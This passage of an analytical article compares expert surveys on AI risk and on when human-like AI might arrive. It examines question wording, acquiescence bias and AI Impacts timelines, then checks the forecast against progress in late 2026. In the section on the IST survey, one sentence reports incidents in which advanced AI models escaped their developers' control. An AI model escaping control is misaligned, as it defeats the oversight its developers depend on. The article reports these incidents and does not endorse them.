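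| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread cybercrime and cyber insecurity | 8th | 8th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 16th | 11th |
| Digital power concentration | 29th | 17th |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 32nd | 18th |

Frontier technologies ranked last in the short term but rose to the middle of the list in the long term. Brink News' *Longer-Term Risks Dominated by Technological and Environmental Concerns* reported that their severity score increased by 35.9 percent between the two periods, more than any other risk's.

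Timing explains some of the gap between third place and last. The Forum's experts answered between 7 September and 5 October 2022, at least eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, while Eurasia Group's analysts had already tried it. Most of what Eurasia Group feared from AI would also count as misinformation in the Forum's scheme, which ranked 16th, so the fairer comparison is between third and 16th. The methods differed too, since Eurasia Group, a consultancy, chose ten stories for its clients, while the Forum averaged the scores of 1,200 people.

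The ChatGPT explanation is less convincing for the Atlantic Council. Its programme heads published their list only eleven days before Eurasia Group's, and they could have included generative AI. But each wrote about their own field, and none of the sixteen programmes was devoted to AI.

The Forum's concluding chapter touched on the long-term question that the Council left out. It gave "the long-term trajectory and impact of transformative AI" as an example of an area where countries had barely begun, if at all, to share data and develop scenarios together.

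## How much does the forecast of human-like AI by 2033 tell us?

In the Atlantic Council's survey, 57 percent of respondents agreed with a loosely worded statement about AGI. That figure is not the chance that human-like AI will exist by 2033.

### From agreement to probability

The share of people who agree that an event will happen can be far higher than the group's average probability for it, since people who think the event only slightly more likely than not can all agree that it will happen. The share can also be lower than the average. If 57 percent of respondents had been certain of AGI and the rest had thought it 40 percent likely, 57 percent would have agreed, but the average probability would have been 74 percent.

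The published answers set some limits if we assume that people agreed when they thought AGI more likely than not and disagreed when they thought it less likely. 81 people agreed and 44 disagreed, not counting those who answered "don't know".

- The average probability is lowest if everyone who agreed was barely above 50 percent and everyone who disagreed was at zero. That gives (81 × 0.5)/125, or about 32 percent.
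- It is highest if everyone who agreed was certain and everyone who disagreed was just below 50 percent. That gives (81 + 44 × 0.5)/125, or about 82 percent.

A fifty-point range is too wide to be a very useful forecast, but we can narrow it by guessing what probability each answer meant. If "strongly agree" meant 90 percent, "somewhat agree" 65, "somewhat disagree" 35 and "strongly disagree" 10, the average would be 55 percent. Other symmetrical guesses mostly give an average between 52 and 58. The group probably thought AGI slightly more likely than not, but this conclusion depends on assumed probabilities that the respondents didn't give.

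### What the wording left open

The phrase "human-like intelligence and creativity" does not specify how many tasks a machine must do, whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or whether physical work counts. One respondent may have agreed with the forecast while imagining a convincing conversation partner, and another while imagining an artificial scientist.

Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* describes a survey of experts and analysts from the following year, in the fall of 2023, which asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. That is a stricter test than the Council's, but at least someone can check whether it has been met. The 231 people who answered were almost evenly split, although their question allowed seven more years than the Council's.

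People also tend to agree with the statements in agree-or-disagree questions, because some find it easier or more polite to agree than to disagree. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Krosnick and Presser's handbook chapter *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010) puts the average effect at about ten percentage points. Across ten studies, for example, an average of 52 percent of people agreed with a statement, but only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite.

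Taking ten points off the AGI result would turn the majority into a minority. That correction is probably too large for this group, since acquiescence is most common among people with little formal education. The Council's respondents were also willing to disagree with other statements in the same list. For example, 59 percent rejected the one about a return trip to Mars.

### What AI researchers expected

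The best comparison comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in the fall of 2023 and compares them with answers from a 2022 survey about a quarter the size.

For each milestone, participants gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of it. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Their results are therefore probabilities, unlike the Council's.

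Their main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told participants to consider whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. They also asked some participants about the "full automation of labor", reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

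| Milestone | 50 percent chance, 2022 survey | 50 percent chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2022, the year of the Council's survey, the researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2060. A straight line between those two points gives about 15 percent for 2033. Even the lowest average consistent with the Council's results, 32 percent, is about twice as high.

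The strategists answered an easier question than the AI researchers did, so they were not necessarily naive. A machine could show human-like intelligence without doing every task or being cheaper than a worker. Nobody asked the AI researchers about the Council's statement, so the difference in wording may explain much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

The researchers' own answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the 2023 survey's forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain this gap. They noted that participants asked about occupations had first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question on tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without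 major disruption.

In a second experiment, half the researchers received fixed years and gave probabilities, while the other half received fixed probabilities and gave years. The fixed-years group put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, compared with 17 years in the other group. The Council also fixed the year, at 2033. If its respondents reacted as the researchers did, they might have given an even earlier date if the Council had asked them when they expected human-like AI. This would have the opposite effect to acquiescence, and there is no good way to tell which effect was larger.

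The researchers' dates are themselves uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that AI experts have no track record on AGI itself, which makes it difficult to know how well calibrated they are. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also suggests that their views were far from settled. ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched between the two surveys.

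### AI in the Council's later surveys

In its November 2023 survey, the Atlantic Council began asking whether respondents expected AI, among several technologies, to have a positive or negative impact on global affairs "on balance" over ten years, according to the appendix of *Global Foresight 2024*. The Council published another AGI result two years later.

| Survey | Expect AGI within ten years | Expect AI's effect to be positive | Expect it to be negative |
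|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 57% | Not asked | Not asked |
| November 2023 | No result in the main findings | 51% | 38% |
| Late 2024 | No result in the main findings | 58% | 29% |
| Late 2025 | 58% (new definition) | 56% | 32% |

The Council changed its definition of AGI between the two editions, so the similar figures may not mean that opinion stood still for three years. In the 2026 edition, it described AGI as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". This is more demanding than the earlier "human-like intelligence" because it covers every mental task. The new definition also drops the word "creativity" and, by mentioning only cognitive abilities, seems to exclude physical work.

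If the new definition is harder to meet and the same share of respondents still expected AI to meet it, respondents may have become more confident. Or they may have reacted to the familiar term "AGI" and paid little attention to the definition. The Council also surveyed a larger and more international group in 2025, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

The Council's own technology experts also disagreed. In the same edition, Graham Brookie called general AI within ten years "highly likely". Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the Council's technology programmes and previously worked on AI policy for the US government, was not certain that current methods would produce it, or that it was possible at all.

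Opinions on AI's effects differed strongly by age. In 2023, Aylward and colleagues found that 56 percent of respondents over fifty expected good effects and 33 percent expected bad ones. Among those under fifty, 39 percent expected good effects and 52 percent expected bad ones. The researchers suggested that people who grew up with digital technology might see its dangers more easily, or that younger workers might fear for their jobs, but the survey could not test either idea.

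This matters because about two-thirds of that sample was over fifty. If the Council had surveyed equal numbers of people above and below that age, roughly 48 percent would have been positive and 43 percent negative, a gap of five points instead of thirteen. Men, who made up most of the sample, were also more positive than women, who were 44 percent positive and 44 percent negative. A younger sample with more women would probably have given a noticeably more negative overall result.

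Aylward and colleagues reported the rise to 58 percent in late 2024 as one of the few encouraging results in that year's survey. The figure slipped the following year, and the share naming technological job losses and economic disruption as the biggest threat to global prosperity rose from 6 to 14 percent. Technology governance also became the top choice for where global cooperation would grow most, at 20 percent, just ahead of climate change.

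Asking about effects "on balance" has a serious weakness because the answers don't show how much danger respondents see. In the AI Impacts survey, about 68 percent of AI researchers in 2023 thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of those optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. All of these optimists could have answered "positive" in the Council's survey, so the 56 percent who gave that answer in 2025 may include many people who consider AI very dangerous.

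### Surveys that asked about governance and danger

By 2026, other organisations were asking foreign-policy and security experts more direct questions about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* asked how advanced AI and the rules around it would reshape the international order by 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, reported that the 350 respondents disagreed on almost everything but agreed that nobody was prepared to govern the AI that could be coming.

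The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked 111 national-security practitioners and policymakers about the risks of AI, including loss of control over advanced systems. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) explained that the survey was meant to show how people in these roles weigh those risks against the strategic pressure to deploy AI.

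According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent of respondents thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Each respondent chose their own threshold, so the 61 percent could include both someone who would tolerate only a 1 percent risk and someone who would tolerate 20 percent, and the figure can't be read as a probability of catastrophe. The survey also closed before several cybersecurity incidents in which developers' most advanced models escaped control, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers.

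These respondents resemble the Council's more closely than AI researchers do, and they were clearly worried. But they answered almost four years later, after far more experience of AI, so we can't assume the 167 strategists would have answered the same way in 2022.

Recent surveys of AI researchers give a less uniform picture. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most, and its *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not".

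The two findings are compatible. A researcher can want slower development because of misinformation or job losses, and a question about the greatest worry doesn't show what the second greatest is. Neither finding provides a new date for human-level AI.

A better survey would connect the arrival of powerful AI with its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does this by asking experts for probabilities under both slow and rapid progress. Their forecasts implied that an AI-related global catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity would be about five times more likely if progress was rapid. This suggests that an expectation of human-like AI within ten years has implications for risk, but a survey has to ask about the risk directly to measure them.

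### The forecast against AI in late 2026

Four years after the survey, there is enough evidence to test some readings of the Council's statement.

Mathematics provides the strongest case for the respondents who agreed. In 2023 the AI researchers expected to wait 27 years, until about 2050, for an even chance that AI could solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a million-dollar reward for each. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

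Credit for that proof is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up his method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the proof is weaker evidence of creativity, but no weaker as evidence of mathematical skill. But *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had also disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and most people would call a mathematician who did that creative.

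The Remote Labor Index is a broader test because it uses ordinary paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large improvement in just over a year, but the model still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

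Physical work is further behind. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, but this was a narrow job. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), general-purpose language models attempted ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A person would not normally fail so often at moving about and handling objects.

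Whether the survey's forecast has already come true therefore depends on what "human-like" means.

| Reading of "human-like intelligence and creativity" | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Produces work that people would call intelligent and creative | Met |
| Matches leading experts in at least one creative field | Met, in mathematics |
| Does most freelance computer work as well as a professional | Not met, but progress is fast |
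| Matches people at every mental task (the Council's 2025 definition) | Not met |
| Matches people at every task, including physical ones | Not met |

On the first or second reading, the forecast came true years before 2033. The fourth is closest to what most people now mean by AGI, and on that reading the forecast looks more likely to come true than it did in 2022. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, progress could speed up further before 2033. Employees may overestimate their own field, but this statement is unlikely to be promotion, because the signatories were asking for tools to slow the field down.

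AI now seems more likely than not to match people at every mental task by 2033. This estimate rests mainly on progress since the survey and very little on the survey itself. It is much less certain that AI will also match people at physical work by then. In 2023 the AI researchers estimated an even chance that a machine could wire a new house within 17 years, or by about 2040. They were far too cautious about mathematics and may be wrong about wiring too, but robotics has not yet had a breakthrough comparable to the one in mathematics.
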